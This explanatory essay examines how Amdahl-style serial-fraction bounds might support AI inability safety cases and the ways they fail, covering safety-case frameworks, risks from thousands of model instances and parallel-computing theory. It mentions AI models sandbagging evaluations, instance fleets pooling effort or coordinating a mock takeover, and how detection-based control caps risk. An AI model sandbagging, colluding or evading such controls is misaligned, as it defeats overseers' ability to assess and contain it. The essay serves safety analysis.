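# Serial-fraction bounds in AI inability safety cases, and how they fail

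## The argument that many copies of a model add no new danger

A serial-fraction bound is a limit on how much faster many workers can finish a job than one worker can, when part of the job has to happen in a fixed order. Computer scientists have used the idea since the 1960s to work out how much extra processors will help. In AI safety, the workers are copies of a model. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, so whoever judges the model's safety has to decide whether a thousand copies could do harm that a single copy could not. One possible answer is that they could do little more, because any dangerous project contains steps that must happen in sequence, and extra copies cannot speed up that sequence.

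### Safety cases and inability arguments

That answer belongs inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport began writing safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made fixed design rules look inadequate. In the paper's account, a safety case has objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer applies. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million.

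An inability argument, the simplest kind of argument to put in a safety case, holds that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried and no safeguards were in place. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain it with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, even an unguarded diamond is safe because of inability. If the robber is able-bodied but in jail, the diamond's safety depends on control, and if the robber is free but firmly committed to the law, it depends on trustworthiness. They also describe a fourth kind of argument, which defers to credible AI advisers. They rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as models improve, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

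The most detailed public example of the form is the cyber risk template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). It was written when models were far weaker and never described a particular model, so it is now of interest for its structure.

The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To make that testable, the developer lists risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a type of harm and a type of target. The developer then concentrates on the risk models with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one of the template's examples, the developer must show that the model does not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

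Nobody can test that directly without staging an attack, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises on which performance tracks the dangerous skill. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver looks for a hidden string and a computer can mark the result. The developer sets pass marks by measuring how people at each skill level perform without the model. Evaluators then run the model on the tasks, either as an automated agent or with people using it, and report whether the scores stayed below the pass marks. They also have to show that they tried hard enough to draw out the model's best performance by varying the prompts, adding tools and fine-tuning it on worked examples.

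Each link in this chain is a claim backed by evidence. The claims are accompanied by defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported by its evidence. Goemans and colleagues list several. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to be bad at. A state might have better training data than the evaluators could get. The model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For some of these, the proposed remedy is a conservative pass mark, so that a model that improved moderately after release would still fall short of the dangerous level.

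### Inability arguments in 2026

In 2024, AI safety cases relied mostly on this kind of reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, held that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, so "arguments based on capabilities evaluations suffice" for the time being. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which presented the cyber template, recommended the method for "some current AI systems". AISI does not appear to have published an inability case of its own in 2026. Its later work on safety cases builds directly on the framework of Clymer and colleagues, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of the field.

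Developers still make inability claims, but fewer than before and mostly about the upper thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is a good example. In September, Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with known weapons, but not the higher one, which concerns replacing rare expert talent. The company held the second judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept safeguards in place regardless. It also judged the model to be well below its human researchers at AI research.

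The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the same mixture. The first of the eight numbered claims in its case on misaligned models is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an inability claim. Most of the others concern how likely misalignment is and whether the company's mitigations would contain the harm. OpenAI has moved further from inability arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company's November account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk*, deals with containment, alignment tests and monitoring.

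Researchers disagree about whether to keep the inability branch. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) keeps "not capable of causing serious harm" as a standard type of claim. It offers refusal training as support, but a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case inherited from Google DeepMind and finds that many of its defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own. The paper relies on control measures instead and sees a strong case for deleting the inability branch. One defeater it leaves open, and rates high, is that scaffolding (the software around a model), tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capability that the evaluated model lacked.

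Other instances of the same model could go on that list. This matters more now than it did in 2024, because the inability claims that still hold tend to concern the most demanding tasks. Those are often long projects, where extra workers would probably help most.

### From one instance to thousands

The 2024 frameworks mostly leave out the number of instances. The template by Goemans and colleagues has no step for it. They evaluate a model, perhaps set up as an agent, against a pass mark, and in their conclusion they leave "larger-scale or more frequent attacks" to later research. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues assumes that anyone with a free account can use the model. It includes a safety margin for better scaffolding and prompting and another for further training, but none for the number of copies people run.

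*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against assuming that a group of harmless instances is itself harmless. Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail when they interact, and such failures often appear only after many rounds of interaction. The paper recommends assembling the whole system in a sandbox, in the configuration that users will encounter, and testing it there. This is laborious for a handful of agents and may be infeasible for thousands.

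Clymer and colleagues addressed the problem earlier and more directly than most. They analyze the "macrosystem", which is all the models, other software and people that a developer deploys. Their example is OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances together with the staff who review flagged outputs. They divide the macrosystem into small subsystems and assess risk in two passes.

The first pass covers harm that one subsystem could cause by itself. A naive model gives each of n subsystems an independent chance p of causing the harm, which makes the overall risk 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at 0.1% and a thousand subsystems, that comes to about 63%, so numbers matter a great deal even when no two instances ever cooperate. Clymer and colleagues reject the model as unrealistic, because a developer who catches a failed attempt will react to it. Suppose the developer withdraws every system as soon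 as it catches one attempt. The risk, given that attempts occur, is then roughly the chance that one succeeds before any is caught:

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of detection, the chance of a success before the first detection is 10%, whether the instances make a hundred attempts or a million. This caps the risk from running more copies, but the cap depends on how the developer responds to detection, so it belongs to a control argument. The cap also weakens if the instances learn from failures that nobody notices. Clymer and colleagues suggest accounting for this by giving the models some practice attempts before measuring their success rate.

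The second pass covers harm that needs several subsystems working together. Instances might all act at once and overwhelm the developer's ability to respond, or threaten to stop running services people depend on. The most important possibility here is what Clymer and colleagues call "Hivemind", in which a large group pools its intelligence to do what no member could do alone, as people did in the Apollo missions. To estimate this ability, they propose measuring the quality of a group's research as it grows from 10 systems to 100 to 1,000. They concede that the models might sandbag as the groups get larger, and that standard capability tests may become impractical with thousands of systems. For example, evaluators would have to fine-tune a thousand systems to coordinate a takeover of a mock AI company.

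A developer can test one instance thoroughly, a small group with effort, and a very large group hardly at all. A safety case therefore needs a way to extend its conclusion from the groups that evaluators have tested to the groups that will exist. Clymer and colleagues would extrapolate from measurements. With a serial-fraction bound, the developer could instead infer the conclusion from the structure of the task without running a thousand instances, which is a large part of the bound's appeal.

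### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. One instance, working alone and without safeguards, is not dangerous: it cannot complete the harmful task in the time available.
2. The task has a sequential core, a set of steps that instances cannot share among themselves because each step needs the result of the one before.
3. That core caps the collective speedup, however many instances join in.
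4. The capped speedup is too small to matter.
5. Therefore many instances are not dangerous either.

The third step rests on Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who set out the reasoning in 1967. Speedup, S, is the time one instance needs for a task divided by the time many instances need. The serial fraction, s, is the share of the single instance's time that goes on steps which instances cannot share. Call the single instance's total time 1. With N instances the sequential part still takes s, while the rest, 1 − s, divides evenly among them and takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup is therefore:

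S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/s, a ceiling called the serial-fraction bound. If anything, the formula overestimates the group's speedup, because it assumes that the shareable work splits perfectly and that coordination takes no time. It also assumes a fixed task, which other speedup laws do not.

If a project would take one instance 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours are steps that must happen one after another, the serial fraction is 0.1. The remaining 900 hours of work can be divided among as many instances as are available.

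| Instances | Hours to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 190 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 109 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.09 | 9.99 |
| No limit | approaches 100 | approaches 10 |

A thousand instances finish in 100.9 hours, a speedup of 9.9, and adding more instances can never raise the speedup above 10. Going from a thousand to ten thousand saves about 49 minutes. This could reasonably reassure someone who had worried that a thousand copies would be a thousand times as dangerous.

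No published safety case appears to state all five steps together, though the pieces exist separately. The first step is the ordinary inability argument of Goemans and colleagues. The middle steps appear in research on efficiency rather than danger. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's formula with AI agents in place of processors and the human thinking that novel work requires as the serial part. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) applies the law to teams of agents and finds that it bounds their speedup. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes seriality as a "hard upper bound" on what parallel work can gain, and holds that some problems are inherently serial. The closest argument in an actual risk assessment is probably Anthropic's case about automated AI research, which also concerns acceleration. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D"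 section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the February 2026 version of that case does not adequately support its conclusion.

The five-step version is therefore a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any one developer. It is still worth considering, because a developer who tests single instances and then deploys thousands on an inability argument needs some reason to think that the number of copies does not matter. That the task has a sequential core is one of the more respectable reasons.

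Only the third step is mathematical. The first comes from evaluations, the second from an analyst's reading of the task, and the fourth from a judgement about the world outside the model.

The first step of the argument does not fully support the third. Speedup is the time one instance takes divided by the time a group takes, so it is defined only if a single instance would eventually finish. An instance that fails a proxy task may be too slow, or it may lack some skill and never finish. In the second case there is no single-instance time to divide, so Amdahl's formula cannot be used to determine whether a group could supply the missing skill, which is the Hivemind worry. A failing score does not by itself distinguish the two cases, so the argument as written works only if the evaluators also report how long one instance would take to finish the task.

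The fourth step depends on a deadline that the formula does not include. If something would reliably stop the example project after 50 hours, no number of instances could finish it in time. If the stop came after 200 hours, ten instances would be enough, and a tenfold ceiling would offer no protection.

While one of the thousand instances works through the 100 sequential hours, the other 999 are idle in Amdahl's formula, leaving 99,900 instance-hours of labour unused. The bound applies only to this project done in this way, and does not limit what else the idle instances might attempt.

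The argument can fail in four ways. People or instances may reorganize the task so that its sequential core shrinks or disappears. Instances may try many routes to the same outcome at once, and only one needs to work. The analyst may have mistaken the usual order of steps for a necessary one. Finally, the bound may be correct but only delay the harm.

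## What the mathematics of speedup proves

The ceiling of 1/s follows from the definition of the serial fraction. A group that carries out the same steps at the same pace as one instance must spend at least as long as that instance on the sequential steps, however quickly it finishes the rest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* rightly describes Amdahl's law as "ultimately just algebra on the definition of 'serial fraction'". No experiment could refute the algebra, but many tasks don't meet the conditions under which it applies.

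### What the bound holds fixed

The proof compares two runs of a single task, so it does not cover a group that takes on a bigger task or a hundred tasks at once.

The bound also holds only if the method stays the same, meaning the steps and the order in which they depend on one another. If someone finds a way to skip half of the sequential steps in the 1,000-hour project, a thousand instances need about 51 hours instead of 101. They then finish almost 20 times as fast as one instance using the old method, which exceeds the ceiling of 10 because that ceiling applies only to the old method.

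Extra workers can also reduce the total amount of work. *Basic Parallel Program Modeling*, a text from Indiana University, gives the example of branch-and-bound search, in which a program discards groups of candidates once it can show that none of them beats the best one so far. Several processors searching at once may find a good candidate early and discard groups that a lone processor would have searched. The speedup can then exceed the number of processors, which Amdahl's formula does not allow. The extra fast memory that comes with extra processors can have the same effect. AI models may benefit similarly, since a thousand instances have a thousand context windows (the text a model can take in at once), while a single instance on a long project keeps running out of room.

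The bound also assumes that the sequential steps take the group as long as they take the single instance. This point mattered most to Amdahl (1967), who was defending the fast single processor against proposals to connect many processors. He concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. In a safety case, faster sequential processing is a problem because it loosens the bound. If a developer times one instance today and later serves the model on hardware that runs it five times faster, the 100 sequential hours fall to 20, and a large group could finish up to 50 times sooner than the timed instance.

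The formula assumes that the rest of the work divides perfectly, but the ceiling holds without that assumption, because imperfect division only makes the group slower.

The algebra does not determine the serial fraction, s. Amdahl's paper, which contains no equations, started from a measurement. For about ten years, "housekeeping" (moving and organizing data) had made up 40% of the instructions executed in production. He thought a dedicated machine might cut that share by a factor of two but probably not three, and that housekeeping "appears to be sequential". These estimates gave him a ceiling on speedup of five to seven times.

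An analyst assessing a project for a safety case has nothing as easy to count as instructions, and when s is small, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the calculated speedup. Gustafson (1988) calculated in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that 1,024 processors give a speedup of 91 if 1% of the work is serial and 48 if 2% is. An analyst who puts a project's serial fraction at 10% when it is really 2% will report a speedup ceiling of 10 instead of 50. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) adapt Amdahl's formula to AI agents in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* and present the result as a back-of-envelope heuristic, not a validated law.

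### Work and span

A serial fraction divides a project into a part that can't be shared among instances and a part that any number of them can share. Real projects have more complicated dependencies, which computer scientists describe using work and span. Work is the time one instance would need to do the whole task. Span, also known as depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

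N instances can do at most N hours of work per hour, so a task takes them at least work/N hours. It also takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, whose length is the span. The time on N instances is therefore at least the larger of work/N and the span.

The total time also has an upper limit of work/N plus span, provided that no instance sits idle while a step is ready to start. All N instances can be busy for at most work/N hours, because by then they would have finished all the work. Whenever some instance is idle, every ready step is already under way, including the next step of the longest remaining chain. Each such hour shortens that chain by an hour, so these hours can add up to no more than the span.

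For the 1,000-hour project on 1,000 instances, work/N is one hour and the span is 100 hours, so the group needs between 100 and 101 hours. Amdahl's figure of 100.9 hours falls inside that range.

With only ten instances the range is much wider, from 100 to 200 hours. Amdahl's formula gives 190, assuming that the shareable work cannot overlap with the sequential steps. If they can overlap, one instance can work through the sequential steps while the other nine share the remaining 900 hours of work, and the whole task takes 100 hours, a speedup of 10 rather than 5.3. So the formula is not a true upper limit on speedup for small groups, though 1/s still is. A safety case that treated Amdahl's figure for the planned number of instances as the worst case could underestimate the speedup by a factor of almost two.

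More often the bound is too high, because the "shareable" part of a project usually has dependencies of its own. Suppose the 900 hours consist of 30 separate 30-hour jobs that can start only after the sequential steps are finished. Suppose also that no job can be split, because each hour's work builds on the last. The span is then 130 hours, the speedup cannot exceed 7.7, and any instances beyond the thirtieth would be idle.

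Coordination also takes time. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do 1.8 times the work of one, since they would sometimes get in each other's way. If coordinating each instance added to the 1,000-hour project delays the whole group by six minutes, the group is fastest with about 95 instances, which finish in 119 hours. A thousand instances need 201 hours, and ten thousand need 1,100, which is longer than one instance would take alone. Coordination time can also grow faster than this. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases the communication overhead quadratically. The overhead grows roughly in line with the number of pairs who might need to talk, which is 499,500 for a thousand instances.

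All of this favours the safety argument, so a developer who leaves these overheads out is being conservative. Relying on them would be riskier, because they depend on how somebody organizes the group, and people get better at organizing.

### When one instance cannot finish

If one instance could never finish the project because some step is beyond it, there is no single-instance time to compare with, and so no serial fraction. A developer can't rescue the bound by dropping the ratio and relying on the span, the claim that any group needs at least 100 hours, because a chain that contains an impossible step has no length either. If the step is impossible for any number of instances, the project is safe for that reason, and the serial fraction adds nothing. The Hivemind worry remains if the step is impossible only for a single instance.

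An instance might also be able to do every step, but not reliably. *The Novelty Bottleneck* gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and so completes a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time. Evaluators who ran such an agent a few dozen times would probably see it fail every time, and might well report that it couldn't do the task.

Suppose three instances now do each step separately and use the majority answer. If their errors are independent, each step comes out right 99.3% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 48% of the time. With five instances per step, it succeeds 89% of the time. The group takes as long as a single instance, so there is no speedup, but the extra copies turn almost certain failure into likely success. A bound on time does not limit gains of this kind, though real gains would be smaller because copies of one model tend to make the same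 mistakes and many steps have no answer to vote on.

If a single instance can finish the task slowly, it is unable to do the task only in the sense that it would miss a deadline. Claiming that a group is unable to do it then means claiming that the span is longer than the deadline, and the serial fraction alone can't show that. Two projects might both have a serial fraction of 0.1, and so a maximum speedup of 10. If a single instance would need 1,000 hours for the first and 100,000 hours for the second, a large group could finish the first in under five days but would need more than a year for the second. Evaluators would therefore have to report the span in hours or days, which requires a list of the steps, how long each takes and which ones depend on which.

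### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson's 1988 paper is the best-known reply to Amdahl. Gustafson worked at Sandia National Laboratories, where his group had just measured speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors. Outside academic research, he argued, hardly anyone takes a problem of fixed size and runs it on more and more processors. People with a more powerful machine run a bigger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and what stays roughly constant is how long they are willing to wait. The serial parts, such as loading the program, mostly do not grow with the problem. On these assumptions the speedup is:

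S = N − s(N − 1)

Gustafson credits the formula to a colleague, E. Barsis. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) explains that it reverses Amdahl's question by calculating how much slower one processor would be than P processors on a problem P times as big. In the formula, s is the serial share of the time the group takes, not of the time one instance takes. With a thousand instances and s = 0.1, the speedup is 900.1.

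Suppose a thousand instances work on a job for 100 hours. For 10 of those hours only one instance can work, and for the other 90 all of them work. A single instance would need 10 + 90 × 1,000 = 90,010 hours to do the same job, which is 900.1 times as long.

Amdahl's formula gives the same speedup for that large job. By his definition, the job's serial fraction is 10/90,010, or about 0.01%, which also yields 900.1. Gustafson's formula likewise gives Amdahl's answer for the original project. A thousand instances spend 100 of their 100.9 hours on sequential steps, so Gustafson's s is 0.991 and the speedup is 9.9. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* makes the general point that Gustafson defined a new serial percentage, based on the time that the parallel machine takes. Anyone who measures 0.1 by one definition and uses it in the other formula will get a speedup that is wrong by a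 factor of about 90.

Gustafson's diagram labels the single-processor run "hypothetical". In the example, that run would take more than ten years, so nobody will ever time this baseline either.

Amdahl's formula gives how much faster a group finishes a fixed task, while Gustafson's gives how much more work the group does in the same time. A safety case about a project of fixed size can still use Amdahl's formula. Gustafson's is more relevant to harms that grow with the amount of work done, and it puts no ceiling on the gain from extra instances.

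### Speed and volume

A thousand instances can get more done without cooperating, by carrying out a thousand separate projects, each at the pace of one instance. The table compares some ways to organize a thousand instances when every project takes 1,000 hours of work, 100 of which must be done in sequence. Like Amdahl's formula, it assumes that coordination takes no time.

| Arrangement | First project finished | Projects finished by hour 1,000 |
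|---|---|---|
| One team of 1,000, one project at a time | 100.9 hours | 9 |
| Ten teams of 100 | 109 hours | 90 |
| A hundred teams of 10 | 190 hours | 500 |
| Every instance alone | 1,000 hours | 1,000 |
| Staggered projects, one started every hour | 101 hours | 900 |

In the staggered arrangement, at full capacity, 100 instances each work through the sequential steps of a different project, while the other 900 complete the shareable work of one project every hour. The first project is finished after 101 hours, and another follows every hour. The arrangement is almost as fast as the single large team and produces a hundred times as many finished projects, because instances that would be idle under Amdahl's formula work on other projects.

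The bound holds in every row, since no project takes less than 100 hours. But showing this does not establish how many projects a large fleet could finish in six weeks. How much that matters depends on the harm. If one finished project is enough to cause a disaster, a second may add little. For harms such as fraud, where the damage grows with the number of victims, the speed of each attempt hardly matters.

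### Problems that seem inherently sequential

The argument about many copies needs a sequential core that no better method can remove. Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, has a precise version of this idea. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million items, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and its square about 400, so a problem in NC might take a few hundred rounds where a sequential method takes millions of steps. Every problem in NC is also in P. The P versus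 NC question is whether P contains anything outside NC.

The P-complete problems are the most likely to be inherently serial. Every problem in P can be translated quickly, in parallel, into any P-complete problem. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give fast parallel methods for every problem in P, which most researchers doubt exist.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* takes that doubt as its starting assumption. It calls a problem inherently serial if it is outside the class TC, which equals NC. It proposes that several important problems are inherently serial, including predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. One of its simpler examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours.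 Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut for predicting the row many steps ahead would be a shortcut for computation in general.

This gives the safety argument some support. According to the paper, a standard language model has a fixed number of layers, too few for a single pass to solve inherently serial problems in general. Reasoning step by step adds the missing sequential computation, but running more copies in parallel does not. A wider computation can sometimes replace a deeper one, but the required width may grow exponentially, beyond what any fleet of instances could supply.

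Nobody appears to have proved that P differs from NC as of early December 2026, although AI has settled several related conjectures this year. OpenAI's October release included a proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The Mathocalypse* that the release did not include P ≠ NP or other famous separations. Fortnow (2026) sees no good approach to proving that every efficient algorithm must fail at some task, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* he judged that Anthropic's November proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, does not supply one. A proof of P ≠ NC would need a similar argument for parallel algorithms.

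The assumption that P ≠ NC could be false. Some widely believed conjectures about the difficulty of problems were disproved in October. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers expected it to take time roughly proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, until an Anthropic model found a method that takes about n<sup>1.9992</sup>. Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog with Fortnow, had noted about two years earlier that the 3SUM conjecture rested largely on many people having tried and failed to find a faster method. P ≠ NP had better support, because a completeness theorem ties the whole class NP to single problems. P ≠ NC has the same kind of support, and the improvement on 3SUM was tiny, so it is probably still reasonable to believe that some problems in P are inherently serial.

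### From theorems to real projects

Even if P ≠ NC, it limits speedup less than the phrase "inherently serial" suggests. Computing a cell in the thousandth row of Rule 110 step by step can involve about a million earlier cells, but all the cells within a row can update at once. The work is about a million steps and the span about a thousand, so enough workers could speed up the calculation about a thousandfold. Complexity theorists still call the problem inherently serial because the number of rounds grows faster than polylogarithmically, but a thousandfold speedup matters to a safety case because it could shorten a project from almost three years to one day.

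The theorems also describe how the required resources grow as inputs get larger without limit. A real project is a single case, so no theorem about growth can establish whether it takes 100 sequential hours or 10.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* notes some further limits. Its claims concern problems in general, so a parallel method might still handle most of the cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may be good enough, and people can sometimes replace a serial problem with a coarser one that is less serial and still useful. Someone trying to bring about an outcome can often use these shortcuts, since they rarely need an exact answer to the hardest version of a problem.

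Analysts usually have only a method that looks sequential, which is much weaker evidence than a theorem about the problem. Gaussian elimination, for example, calculates the determinant of a matrix one column at a time, but other methods calculate determinants very quickly in parallel. Fortnow describes a much broader result: every small computation that builds a polynomial of moderate degree by adding and multiplying has an equivalent with a depth of about (log n)², so none of these computations has to be a long sequence of steps.

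Bipartite matching is a more recent case. The task is to pair off two groups, such as workers and jobs, when only some pairs are acceptable. The classical method adds one pair at a time, rearranging existing pairs to make room. *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as one that "appears inherently sequential". Its best parallel version still takes time proportional to n<sup>2/3</sup>.

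In 1979 the mathematician László Lovász took a different approach. He wrote the acceptable pairs as a matrix, filled it with random numbers and calculated its rank, which many processors can work out together quickly. The rank shows, with high probability, whether a complete pairing exists, and in the 1980s other researchers extended the idea to finding the pairing itself. In *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, Aaronson describes the question of whether a fast parallel method could work without random numbers as a central problem that had been open since the 1980s. Chatterjee and colleagues solved it in June 2026. The classical method still looks sequential, but a lower limit based on it would have been wrong by 1979.

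Most dangerous projects are not defined precisely enough for a theorem to apply, and many of their sequential steps are not computations. *The Novelty Bottleneck* gives as examples laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval, which take time however quickly anyone thinks. Physical waits like these may be the firmest part of a sequential core. Complexity theory does not apply to them, so evidence about how long they must take has to come from people who do the work and from records of similar projects.

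## Tasks once thought sequential: reorganized work and misidentified steps

Records of past projects show the order in which people did things, but usually not why. If step B always came after step A, B may have needed something that A produced, such as a measurement, a part or a permit. That method then required the order, though somebody may later find a method that avoids it. It is also possible that B needed nothing from A and came second only because the same person did both.

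Changing the method can remove a real dependency between steps, and an analyst can also count a dependency that never existed. In both cases, the analyst's sequential core is too long, so a large group of instances can finish sooner than the serial-fraction bound seems to allow.

### Running totals

Suppose a shopkeeper takes 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 pounds over eight days and wants the running total after each day. The obvious method adds each day's takings to the total so far. This requires seven additions, and each one needs the result of the one before, so a second worker would have nothing to do. The serial fraction is 1, so the bound allows no speedup.

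Computer scientists call running totals prefix sums, and they have another way to calculate them, which gives each number to a different worker. In the first round, all the workers add the number one place to their left. In the second, they add the number now two places to their left, and in the third, the number now four places to their left. Workers with nobody that far to their left keep what they have.

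| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

The last row contains the running totals. After one round each worker holds the sum of up to two neighbouring numbers, after two rounds up to four, and after three rounds up to eight. This works because the grouping of additions doesn't affect the result, so (3 + 1) + 4 equals 3 + (1 + 4).

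The three rounds take 7, 6 and 4 additions, or 17 in all. The parallel method therefore does more than twice the work in less than half the time. For a list of about a million numbers, it replaces a million successive additions with 20 rounds that total about 20 million additions. Other versions use about two million additions but need almost 40 rounds. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) places prefix sums in the lowest level of NC, where the calculation's depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input size.

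Someone working alone would never choose the parallel method, because 17 additions take longer than seven. Records of how individuals work are therefore unlikely to contain such methods, and the 1,000-hour project could also have one that the records don't show. Suppose somebody finds a new method for the project that takes 3,000 hours of work, only 20 of which must happen in order.

| Instances | Old method (hours) | New method (hours) |
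|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 190 | 318 |
| 26 | 135 | 135 |
| 100 | 109 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 23 |

A thousand instances finish in about 23 hours, 43 times faster than one instance using the old method and well above the supposed cap of 10. Amdahl's law still applies to the new method. Its serial fraction is 20/3,000, or 0.67%, so adding instances can make it at most 150 times as fast as one instance using the same method.

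The new method is slower for groups of fewer than 26 instances. Evaluators who tested groups of five, ten and twenty could see capable instances correctly choose the old method every time, and would get no warning that a much larger group should choose the new one.

### Amdahl's estimate and the Sandia machine

In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl estimated that a typical workload would spend about 25% of its instructions on housekeeping and that about 10% of the remaining operations would have to run in order. Together, these estimates imply a maximum speedup of about three times. He also expected the irregular boundaries and uneven materials of real physical problems to cut a parallel machine's performance by a further factor of roughly three to ten.

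Doubts of this kind lasted for two decades. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* traces much of the pessimism to assumed serial fractions of 1% to 5%. A 1% serial fraction caps the speedup at 100 and a 5% fraction caps it at 20, which makes a machine with a thousand processors look like a waste of money. After a conference in November 1985, Alan Karp challenged researchers to show a speedup of at least 200 on a real scientific program.

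Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, met the challenge at Sandia with three programs that simulated waves, fluids and the strain on a beam. When they gave 1,024 processors the same problem as a single processor, the speedups were 502 to 637, with serial fractions of 0.06% to 0.1%. When they let the problem grow with the machine, as Gustafson's formula assumes, the speedups were 1,009 to 1,020, and the equivalent serial fractions fell to between 0.0003% and 0.001%.

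The team's speedup of 637 was consistent with Amdahl's law, which limits a program with a serial fraction of 0.06% to a speedup of about 1,700. But within days of the team's award, according to the NASA report *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), major newspapers were suggesting that somebody had disproved the law. The mistake was in the guess about how large serial fractions had to be.

Part of that guess came from mistaking parallelizable work for sequential work. To start a job, the host computer had to copy the program to every processor, which took 61 seconds for 512 processors when it copied to one at a time. The copies didn't depend on each other and were made in order only because a single machine sent them all. Gustafson and his colleagues had each processor that received the program help pass it on, which cut the loading time to 1.3 seconds. On the full machine, their method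 was 83 times faster than copying to one processor at a time.

Other savings came from reorganizing the work. Gustafson and colleagues added up one number from each processor in ten rounds by having the processors exchange partial sums in pairs, much as in the running totals above. Programmers had generally thought of this as a serial job, which would take about a thousand steps on this machine. The team also rearranged the data in the fluid program, which cut the exchanges between neighbouring processors from more than 400 per time step to 48.

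Even their measured serial fractions overstate how much of the work was sequential. The wave program took 12,780 seconds on one processor, so it would have taken 12.5 seconds if divided perfectly among 1,024. It actually took 20 seconds, and Amdahl's formula gives a serial fraction of 0.06% for that speedup. But 4.2 of the 7.5 lost seconds were not caused by steps that had to run in order. Each processor now had only a small patch of the simulated area, so it spent a larger share of its time starting up loops in the code. All the processors lost this time simultaneously, without waiting for one another.

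Three programs that a skilled team had tuned for one machine show that a serial fraction can depend heavily on how hard people have tried to reduce it, though they can't show what the average program was like in 1967. Amdahl understood that such progress is hard to forecast. He wrote of the bottlenecks in computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks", but pointed out that engineers had overcome each one so far. He was talking about single processors, though, and was less hopeful about parallel ones.

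### Functions that cryptographers designed to be sequential

The Sandia programs were ordinary software that nobody had tried to make sequential. Cryptographers have deliberately tried to design sequential calculations, so their work is a much harder test. A verifiable delay function is a calculation that is meant to take a set time even on a machine with enormous numbers of processors, but anyone can check its result quickly.

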